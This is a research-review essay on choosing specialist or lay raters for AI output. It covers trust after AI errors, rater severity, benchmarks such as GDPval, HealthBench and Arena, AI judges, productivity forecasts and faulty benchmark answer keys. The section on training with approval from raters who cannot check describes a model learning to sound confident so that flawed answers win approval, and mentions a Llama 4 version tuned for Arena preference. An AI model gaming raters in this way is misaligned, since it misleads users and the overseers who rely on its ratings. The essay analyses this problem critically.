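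Specialists working in their own field are more like the participants who learned the correct answers, because they can often confirm an error for themselves. This evidence suggests they would lose some trust in a system that keeps making errors. But the experiments did not vary whether the fifth question came from the same field as the earlier errors, so they can't show whether the loss of trust would spread to other fields.

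Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on questions in those subjects, but no better at resisting the adviser. Self-rating is a rough measure of expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real specialists. Greater confidence did help participants whose first answer was right: their predicted rate of persuasion fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Knowledge that makes people justifiably confident can therefore help them resist a particular error, whether or not it changes how they treat the adviser later.

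The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers drawn from the other participants. Everyone receiving advice learned the correct answers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. People therefore paid more attention to an AI's record than to a person's, the opposite of what we would expect if they were especially prone to forget an AI's errors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human advisers often knew little about the questions and may have argued badly even for correct answers, which would have made a good record less useful to them.

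### Familiar topics and the decision to check

An error in one field can lower people's trust in AI in other fields only if they notice it, and familiarity with a topic does not reliably lead people to look for errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, three of which were right and three wrong. Participants could check the answers anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Neither familiarity with the topic nor the correctness of the chatbot's answer made a significant difference.

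When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic did worse. Each standard-deviation increase in familiarity raised the odds of agreeing with the wrong answer by about 52% and lowered the odds of choosing the correct one by about 36%. But among people who felt equally familiar with the topic, those more confident in their final answer were more likely to be correct.

This result is only weak evidence against the claim that people find more flaws in their own field, because familiarity here meant much less than specialism. The researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results. For the question of which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who had read a little about deadly animals might well have seen the mosquito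 mentioned and found the answer plausible. Participants also rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so a convincing answer may have made the topic feel familiar.

People also start with different levels of trust in different fields. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people an AI answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, sometimes with sources or a statement of the AI's confidence. These additions had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers with or without the additions. A doctor who trusts AI less on medicine than on gardening may therefore do so without having seen it fail at either. Researchers need to measure trust before and after an error to know whether the error changed it.

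People sometimes avoid AI in their own field for reasons other than its errors. Chen and Leitch (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Expertise*, interviewed 14 graduate students about their use of chatbots. Students with artistic backgrounds kept creative work for themselves but handed over coding, while programmers first wanted to know that they could solve a coding problem alone. One called this "kind of an ego thing". A designer who uses AI for everything except design may therefore be acting out of pride in the work, even though an observer might assume that the designer had seen AI fail at design and ignored that failure when using it elsewhere.

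The students also tended to trust AI more on tasks where they could check its output. They could see whether code ran, but one "just couldn't trust" a chatbot to explain difficult academic texts. Crichton described the opposite pattern. The study is small and its participants were all on one master's course, but it suggests that some people are more cautious about an answer because they can't check it.

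### A direct test of amnesia

None of these studies showed specialists an AI system's errors in their own field and then measured their trust in it in other fields. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) came close to this test. Thirty students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering, read AI-written and human-written texts on eight public issues, four of which involved chemistry, and gave an opinion on each issue. Participants were less likely to change their minds on the chemistry issues, and they found texts labelled as AI-generated as helpful as those labelled as human. But the researchers had checked every text for accuracy and planted no errors, so the study could not test whether noticing errors in the chemistry texts lowered trust in AI on other subjects.

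The amnesia claim, as Crichton and Nielsen stated it, is therefore still untested. The indirect evidence is mixed. People ignored single answers on unrelated subjects, but they lost trust after confirmed errors and tended to assume that an AI system's ability at one task indicates its ability at others.

A direct test could start by asking chemists and historians how accurate they expect a particular AI system to be in each field, and how closely they think its accuracy in the two fields is related. Each specialist would then mark 40 of the system's answers in their own field. A random half of the specialists would get a set with 90% correct answers, and the other half a set with 70%. All of them would then estimate the system's accuracy in the other field and decide which of its answers there to rely on, and they would be paid for each good decision.

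Carry-over would be the difference between the two groups' estimates for the other field, divided by the difference between their estimates for their own field. If the groups differ by 20 points on their own field and 10 on the other, carry-over is 0.5. Researchers could compare this figure with the actual correlation between the two fields across current models. If that correlation were 0.5, carry-over near zero would be a mistake. For some specialists, the mistake might be a false belief about AI rather than amnesia, because they might have said at the start that they thought the fields were unrelated.

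The researchers could test for forgetting by asking the specialists a week later how many errors they had seen and having them estimate the system's accuracy again. "Amnesia" would be accurate if both the memory of the errors and the distrust had faded. If specialists remembered the errors accurately but trusted the system as much as before, something other than forgetting would have to explain their trust. Another group could mark the same answers attributed to a human generalist, to show whether people treat AI differently from other sources that cover many subjects.

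## Choosing people to rate AI work

Companies that need AI work rated now have to choose raters before the missing experiments are done. Hiring raters from within the field makes sense if the work contains flaws that matter, only specialists can see them, any extra harshness specialists bring is tolerable, and the flaws they catch are worth their fees. Each of these conditions holds for only some work.

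### Testing the argument for specialists

How much a flaw matters depends on what the work is for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI work with human work from their own occupation. When GPT-5's work lost, the researchers asked other professionals how bad it was. They most often rated it usable but weaker. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including roughly 3% when they rated it catastrophic. An employer who only needs a usable draft could miss most of these flaws and lose little.

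Errors matter more in medicine. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in AI answers to medical questions and had 12 clinical reviewers assess a sample. In 80% of the reviews, the clinicians judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

The second premise, that only specialists can see the flaws, is often too strong. Radiologists did see more in the first X-ray experiment, but some errors are easy to catch. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in careful human rating, describes a public vote won by an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Any voter with a calculator could have found that the rectangle has nearly twice the area. Scientists judging answers about their own papers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* also missed subtle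 fabrications and citation errors, which a checklist of error types seemed to help them notice. Giving raters a search engine or a checklist may therefore help as much as finding a better-qualified rater.

Severity does little harm when raters choose between two answers, but it matters when answers must reach a pass mark. In the hypothetical batch of 100 answers described earlier, the severe specialist rejected 26 of the 70 sound ones. An organisation can measure severity and correct for it only if it has planned to.

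Cost is the hardest premise to judge in general. GDPval graders took an average of 109 minutes on a first comparison, which costs $86 at median wages. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per AI model on each of 220 tasks, which would cost about $170,000 per model at that rate. The real cost may have been lower, because graders probably worked faster when they saw a task again, or higher, because people with their experience usually earn more than the median.

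In the hypothetical batch, the ordinary specialist missed 6 flawed answers and the outsider missed 21, with the same number of false alarms. If the specialist charges $86 per answer and the outsider $20, the specialist catches 15 more flaws for an extra $6,600, or $440 per flaw. That is worth paying to check advice on drug doses, but not advice on fish batter.

### Why more outside raters may not help

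Several outsiders can be a poor substitute for one specialist, even if they cost less. Suppose each outsider catches 30% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If nine of them judge independently and the majority decides, they catch only about 10% of the flawed answers, fewer than one outsider catches alone, because five out of nine rarely notice the same flaw. If a single flag is enough to reject an answer, the nine catch about 96% of the flawed answers but also reject about 61% of the sound ones.

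Rules between these extremes work better. Rejecting an answer only when it gets at least three flags catches 54% of flawed answers and rejects only 5% of sound ones. With hundreds of independent outsiders, about 30% would flag each flawed answer and about 10% would flag each sound one, so rejecting any answer that more than 20% of them flag would separate the two almost perfectly.

This assumes that every outsider has a 30% chance of catching every flaw. But some flaws may be invisible to all of them. Suppose that every outsider sees the flaw in 22% of the flawed answers, while the other 78% look to them exactly like sound answers, so each outsider flags 10% of those by chance. Each outsider still catches 30% overall, but pooling their judgements now helps much less.

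| Rule for rejecting an answer | Sound answers rejected | Flawed answers rejected, independent raters | Flawed answers rejected, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outsider flags it | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Any of nine flags it | 61% | 96% | 70% |
| At least two of nine | 23% | 80% | 40% |
| At least three of nine | 5% | 54% | 26% |
| A majority of nine | 0.1% | 10% | 22% |

When raters from outside the field share a blind spot, a majority vote catches the 22% of flawed answers that everyone can see and almost none of the others, no matter how many outsiders vote. Rules that require fewer votes to reject an answer catch more of the flawed answers, but only because they reject answers at random, including sound ones.

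Real groups of outsiders probably fall between the last two columns. In the kneecap study, only the specialists gave lower scores on advanced questions, which would fit a blind spot shared by laypeople and doctors from other specialties.

A cheaper arrangement is to have outsiders screen every answer and specialists re-examine only the answers they flag. Flaws that outsiders can't recognize would still get through, so specialists should also check a random sample of the answers that outsiders passed. If many of those answers turn out to be flawed, the screening isn't working.

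### How close the match must be

It is often not enough for a rater to belong to the same profession. GDPval's graders come from the relevant occupation, and its recruits had at least four years' experience in theirs (14 on average) and had passed an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. This recruitment is careful, but one occupation can contain very different specialisms, so a patent lawyer may be an outsider when rating a divorce agreement.

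Medical tests of AI face the same problem. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a panel of 11 physicians reviewed 100 tasks from 21 subspecialties. Unless most of them practise in two subspecialties, some tasks went to reviewers from outside the field. Scale Labs, which runs a platform for comparing AI models, sorts users into 12 professional categories by the latest job title on their résumés. These categories give some information about the voters, but they don't distinguish a kidney specialist from a dermatologist.

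The scientists who judged answers about their own papers were as closely matched to the material as raters can be. One of them noticed that an answer about testing a microphone array had confused the order of the tests. An AI developer who read the same answer noted only that it lacked detail. Few tasks need a rater who wrote the underlying paper, though, and authors may be touchy about how others describe their work.

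Choosing raters for their ability to catch the likely errors is safer than choosing them by job title. Before hiring, an organisation can plant typical errors in sample answers and see which candidates find them. A nurse who reliably catches dosing errors is a better rater of dosing advice than a surgeon who misses them. One answer may also need two raters, such as a pharmacist to check the dose and an obstetrician to check the risks in pregnancy.

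### Measuring discernment and severity

The same method can monitor raters after they start work. The organisation first collects answers that specialists have verified as sound, then makes copies with a single planted error in each. Farrow and colleagues similarly had an AI model insert one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. A program and a second AI model checked every result, and clinicians reviewed a sample, but nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. Without that step, a rater who finds a real mistake in a "sound" answer will be recorded as raising a false alarm and will look too severe.

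Raters then receive answers with planted errors and sound controls, mixed in with their normal work, but no rater sees both versions of the same answer. Each rater's hit rate (H) on the planted errors and false-alarm rate (F) on the sound controls give their discernment (d′) and severity (c).

Small tests are unreliable. With 50 planted errors and 50 controls, a specialist whose true d′ is 2.1 will usually score between about 1.5 and 2.7, and an outsider whose true d′ is 0.76 will usually score between about 0.2 and 1.4. With 20 of each, the ranges overlap, and an outsider could score as high as a specialist by luck.

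Once H and F are known, the organisation can correct a rater's verdict on a whole batch:

q = (s − F) / (H − F)

Here s is the share of answers the rater flagged, and q is the estimated share that are flawed. In the hypothetical batch, the ordinary specialist flagged 31% of the answers, the severe specialist 54% and the outsider 16%. The formula gives about 30%, the true figure, for all three. A calibrated outsider can therefore help estimate how many answers are flawed, but not which ones. A one-point error in s changes the outsider's estimate by 5 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary specialist's. The formula works only if real errors are about as easy to catch as the planted ones.

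Scores on a scale need a different correction. If a rater gives verified sound answers an average of 7 when they deserve an 8, adding a point to that rater's scores removes the severity. Comparing a specialist's scores on ordinary answers with laypeople's is a poor way to work out the correction, because the specialist may have taken points off for real flaws, and the correction would add them back. A rater may also need different corrections for different kinds of work, since the same person can be strict about prose and lenient about statistics.

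Raters' severity can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) investigates rising standards among the public voters on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models. Many of the models there are fixed versions that people judged repeatedly over many months. If an unchanged model gets worse verdicts on comparable questions, the voters have become stricter. An organisation can check its own raters for this change by putting a few old answers into every new batch.

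### Same-occupation graders in GDPval

GDPval covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and its researchers have published 220 of them. Graders see the request, any reference files, and unlabelled work from a person and an AI model, and rank the work. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement here is 1 minus the difference between two graders' verdicts, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two graders choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 71% is modest agreement for people in the same occupation. They judged style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement may be about taste, and some may come from graders working outside their specialism. One grader's verdict is therefore weak evidence, so there is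 good reason to use three graders per sample, as GDPval does.

OpenAI has not reported a GDPval score for every new model. It gave none for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). A separate version, GDPval-AA, gives models Elo ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in February with a rating of 1633, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Elo ratings compare models with one another, but by themselves they can't show whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, which the original GDPval was meant to measure.

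### Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench uses specialists at an earlier stage. Physicians write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, and an AI model then checks each answer against it. The benchmark has 5,000 medical scenarios and about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The criteria can be reused, so testing another model costs little.

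OpenAI found that its AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which averages the grader's performance on criteria that doctors marked "met" and those they marked "not met", with 1 as a perfect score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) closely reproduced this result, at 0.707. But the check covers only the 34 criteria that many scenarios share. It excludes criteria that were each written for a single conversation, which made up 85% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's AI summaries.

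A grader can also apply a rubric perfectly and still miss a dangerous error. Farrow and colleagues used the same rubrics to score original answers and copies with a planted error. If each tie counts as half a win, the original won about 60% of the HealthBench comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Ties were the most common result. Wrong doses and treatment thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics caught least well, although the clinical reviewers agreed strongly that such errors could affect care. Changing the AI grader made little difference to the overall result.

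A rubric covers only what its author anticipated. A doctor reading the answer might notice a hundredfold overdose that no criterion mentions. HealthBench's rubrics therefore draw on specialists' knowledge of what a good answer contains, but not on their ability to notice the unexpected.

Rubrics can also favor longer answers, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical material and raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for length, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6.

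A newer benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations that physicians wrote with a clinical version of ChatGPT. It has 525 cases and a length-adjusted score, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Three or more physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. Yet the benchmark did worse than HealthBench in the planted-error test, with results close to chance. Its rubrics average about 2 criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench, so more careful writing did not make up for checking fewer facts.

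### Public votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets visitors write any prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, then learn the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena*, an early account of the site, that public votes were "in good agreement" with those of expert raters. That is reassuring about the models of that time, but the differences between today's leading models may be harder to see.

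The website now has separate expert and occupational rankings, which Arena (2026) describes as filters on prompts. The expert ranking selects prompts by expert contributors, and the occupational rankings select prompts associated with a profession. The person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, so the voter on a prompt full of legal detail may well be a lawyer, but may also be a client who has copied a paragraph from a contract.

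These filters can change the results considerably. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, but on expert prompts Claude led 1545 to 1440. Under the usual Elo formula, a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of comparisons. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. However, the expert prompts were also harder, so Claude may have been better at hard questions. To separate the two explanations, LMArena would need to show the same answers to experts and to other voters.

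A vote for the better of two answers doesn't show that it is good. One joke can be less bad than another when neither is worth telling (AI Engineer, 2026). Arena also lets voters choose "both bad", and the share of such votes measures dissatisfaction directly. It has also introduced "sentiment control", a statistical adjustment meant to separate an answer's emotional tone from its substance. Adjustments like this can remove a known bias in voters' preferences, but can't make up for knowledge the voters lack.

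### Dividing the criteria

Another approach gives specialists and laypeople different parts of the job. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists, lay users and AI models to write criteria for judging AI answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. Specialists wrote criteria about facts, misconceptions and long-term learning. Lay users focused on presentation and ease of use, and the AI models focused on whether an answer followed the instructions.

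All three groups wrote criteria twice, once after reading only the prompt and again after seeing an answer. Specialists often wrote their factual criteria from the prompt alone, so they could contribute early without reading every answer. After seeing an answer, all the groups wrote more about features it already contained, which risks building its flaws into the standard. But specialists, unlike the AI models, also added criteria in response to errors they noticed.

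The researchers therefore propose a staged workflow that uses each group for what it does best. This division of labour is sensible, but they compared criteria and did not test whether the workflow produces more accurate ratings, so there is no agreement figure to compare with GDPval's 71%. The planted-error results suggest that specialists should also read a sample of finished answers at the end, because their early criteria will not cover every mistake.

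### How far AI judges agree with specialists

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong AI judges agreed with people on everyday questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between pairs of answers in their own fields. AI judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

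In most newer studies, AI judges' agreement with specialists is closer to the specialists' agreement with each other. GDPval's AI grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The AI grader agreed with them less on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own work. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that in MedHELM, a set of medical tests, ratings from a panel of AI judges had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

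Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared AI judges with blinded clinicians choosing between two medical answers. The best judge's agreement with the clinicians (kappa) was 0.58, or 0.72 without ties. The researchers used only pairs on which all the clinicians agreed, which were probably the easier ones. On safety, kappa was 0.31, but the clinicians agreed with each other no better.

More precise questions help raters agree. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles with detailed yes-or-no criteria for judging health advice, and agreement between the AI judge and six medical experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. The increase may show that the AI and the experts can apply the same checklist, but it doesn't show that the checklist contains everything important.

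Agreement with specialists is also a poor measure of whether an AI judge finds errors, because the judge can agree with them on most answers and still miss the few that are dangerous. The AI judges that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used to check training data found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These numbers are tiny, but an overall agreement figure can hide such misses. Organisations should therefore test AI judges as they would test people, using answers with planted errors and correct answers as controls.

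AI judges do better when compared with non-specialists. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted factual errors in one of two long answers. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 78% with a more detailed one. It reached about 80% with either prompt when it could check facts through web search. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. An AI judge that can search may already be a better choice for checking ordinary facts than a layperson who doesn't search.

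### When laypeople are the right raters

Laypeople can best judge whether an answer is clear to them, whether they welcome its tone and whether they could use it. If a kidney specialist finds a leaflet easy to follow, laypeople may still find it hard. Asking laypeople what they need is also simpler than having specialists guess, as the asthma study did. The same applies to fiction meant for general readers.

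Raters should resemble the intended audience. University students are poor stand-ins for elderly patients, and people with a new diagnosis may want different things from people who have had the illness for years. Testing raters' understanding directly also helps. For example, asking them when they would call a doctor can reveal that an answer they rated as clear misled them.

Organisations should keep lay and specialist scores separate. If laypeople give an answer 9 out of 10 for clarity and a specialist gives it 2 for accuracy, the average of 5.5 makes the answer look mediocre when it is actually very clear but inaccurate. It is safer to require a minimum score for accuracy and then use the lay ratings to choose among the answers that pass.

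### Training on approval from people who can't check

Ratings have a larger effect when developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. This process checks correctness only if the raters do, so it doesn't train the model to avoid flaws they can't see.

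Suppose a model's best guesses on a set of questions are right 40% of the time, and raters approve of 60% of "I don't know" answers. Outsiders who flag 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will approve of 78% of the guesses, so training on their approval teaches the model to guess. Specialists who flag 80% of wrong answers and the same 10% of right ones will approve of only 48% of the guesses, so training on their approval teaches the model to say "I don't know."

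Now suppose the model learns to write more confidently, and outsiders flag only 10% of its wrong answers. Their approval rate rises from 78% to 90%, though the model is still right only 40% of the time. A developer who tracked only approval would conclude that the model had improved. Adding more outsiders with the same blind spot would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading approval rate.

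Developers can tune a model to win people's approval. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on Arena that was "customized" to optimise for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The episode doesn't show that the customised version was less accurate.

Specialists' rubrics reduce the problem but don't remove it, because training on rubric scores does not penalise errors that the rubrics miss. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which such training made answers more complete but less factually accurate. Developers can directly reward results that can be checked, such as code that passes its tests. For other work, they can pay specialists to check a sample, or try methods such as debate between AI systems, which are meant to help raters see flaws they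 would otherwise miss. They also need a set of questions with reference answers that they never use for training. If raters' approval rises while accuracy on those questions stays flat, the model is learning to please them.

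## Judging how capable AI is

People form opinions about how capable AI is by judging single answers, and they act on those opinions when they hire, invest or write safety rules. If they judge AI harshly inside their own field and leniently outside it, they would overestimate what it can do in other fields, where they miss its flaws, and underestimate it in their own, where they focus on the remaining flaws and give too little credit for everything else. A hospital manager might buy a tool that can't do the job, while the doctors dismiss one that could do half of it.

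Everyone is an outsider to most occupations, so the same person could judge AI too harshly in their own field and too leniently in others. They would then expect AI to transform other people's work but not their own.

### "Most jobs" and "my job"

In surveys, American workers roughly follow the pattern of judging AI harshly inside their field and leniently outside it. In the Philadelphia Fed's *It's You, Not Me* (2026), 62.9% of 2,632 employed adults agreed that AI is affecting the job market overall, but only 27% agreed that it is affecting their own job and career opportunities.

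Both answers could be accurate. Suppose AI is affecting 27 of every 100 jobs. If everyone answered correctly, 27% would say that AI was affecting their own job, and 100% would say that it was affecting the job market, since a change to that many jobs changes the market. Unbiased answers would then produce a gap of 73 points, about twice the one in the survey.

The answers also vary by industry. The bank subtracted the percentage of people who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. For people's own jobs, the result ranged from +7 in information, professional and business services to −41 in construction. For the job market, it ranged only from +34 to +61. Accurate answers would also show this pattern, because people in different industries have different jobs but are describing the same market.

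A more revealing survey would ask what share of jobs AI is affecting. If the average guess were 60% while 27% of a representative sample said AI was affecting their own job, at least one of those figures must be wrong. To find out whether expertise explains the difference, researchers would need to ask bookkeepers and people in other jobs the same question about bookkeeping. They should also ask bookkeepers about other bookkeepers, because someone who expects AI to change bookkeeping but not her own job may be optimistic about herself rather than aware of AI's mistakes.

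In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. They expected AI to take even longer to match them at AI research, and they again gave a late date for their own work when Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023.

This order fits the everyday pattern, but AI research may be harder to automate than driving a truck. The researchers were also outsiders to surgery who knew far more about AI than most surgeons do. Surgeons' forecasts for both occupations would help separate the effect of knowing an occupation from the effect of knowing AI.

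AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The dates researchers predicted for AI to do their own work may therefore have been too late, but helping researchers work faster falls far short of replacing them.

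### Three forecasts of one experiment

METR also ran an experiment whose result both insiders and outsiders tried to predict. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor and Claude models from that period.

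The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the overall result. The table converts each answer into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
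| Economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Both groups of outside experts overestimated AI by more than the programmers did, as the everyday pattern predicts. But the pattern also predicts that the programmers would underestimate AI, whereas they were 43 minutes too optimistic before doing the work and still 39 minutes too optimistic afterwards.

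The error also did not shrink steadily with distance from the field. The machine learning experts presumably knew much more about programming than the economists, yet their forecasts were almost identical. Of the three groups, only the programmers knew these particular projects. The programmers estimated each task separately, while the experts predicted a single average, so the 15-minute difference between them is only a rough comparison.

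The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. If Becker and colleagues had asked them only to rate the code, they might have looked like harsh specialists, but they also thought AI was saving them a fifth of their time. Screen recordings suggest how both could happen. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and checking, and they may not have noticed how much time those tasks took in total.

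AI slowed the programmers more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on breakdowns of such a small sample, but the finding fits the study of neurologists, in which specialists in nerve disease also had less to gain from AI. A specialist who rightly finds AI no help may still be wrong to conclude that it wouldn't help a newcomer.

### Later measurements

These results describe tools from early 2025, and the results for newer tools are probably different. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

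METR considers even these figures unreliable, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI might have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The lower pay of $50 an hour, instead of $150, may also have put people off. The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

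The programmers' forecasts may still have contained useful information about where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the programmers had some discernment and a lenient default, in the terms used for raters, because they could tell which tasks suited AI even when they overestimated the benefit.

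In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI encourages people to do quick jobs that don't matter much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious, and METR leans weakly towards thinking it made them more accurate.

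Seven people claimed in at least two answers that AI had multiplied the value of their work tenfold or more. METR could inspect public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Specialists in 2026 still seem able to overestimate how much AI helps them, though nobody measured the typical respondent's actual gain.

Researchers can get round people's reluctance to give up AI by comparing two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot measures progress between models without asking anyone's opinion of them, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

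### When the specialists' answers are wrong

Even tests with reference answers depend on the opinions of specialists, who write the answers and make mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, gave the correct final answer to 49.

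Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had written the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's answers. If there were five such answers, for example, the corrections would have raised its score from 88% to 98%.

The researchers describe rechecking only apparent failures, so corrections could only raise a score. This bias is probably less serious here than it would be on a multiple-choice test, where a model can match a mistake in the answer key by luck. The answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess, so when Astra and a physicist agreed, both were probably right.

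The same problem is far more common in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions in their own subfields. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed 98 of 202 HLE physics questions on every attempt. The physicists attributed only 8 of these failures to the model. In 4 cases the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its reference answer was faulty.

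After the researchers removed those 86 questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions the model had failed from the list of 202 would have raised the score to about 82%, so the improvement is meaningful only if the physicists were right to call the questions faulty. They could see the model's responses, and a persuasive derivation may have swayed some of them. A second test in the same study is more convincing because the experts dropped only one question. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the physics of materials, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

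Other audits of HLE have also found many faults, but they count different things.

- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. This count leaves out questions that were merely ambiguous.
- A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, put the share of chemistry and biology answers that were probably wrong at about 30%.
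- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may have corrected only the worked explanation, so this doesn't mean that 1,143 answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, on average.

HLE's organisers probably made the problem worse by keeping questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly, because a question with a wrong reference answer easily passes that filter. TheoPhysEval had no such filter.

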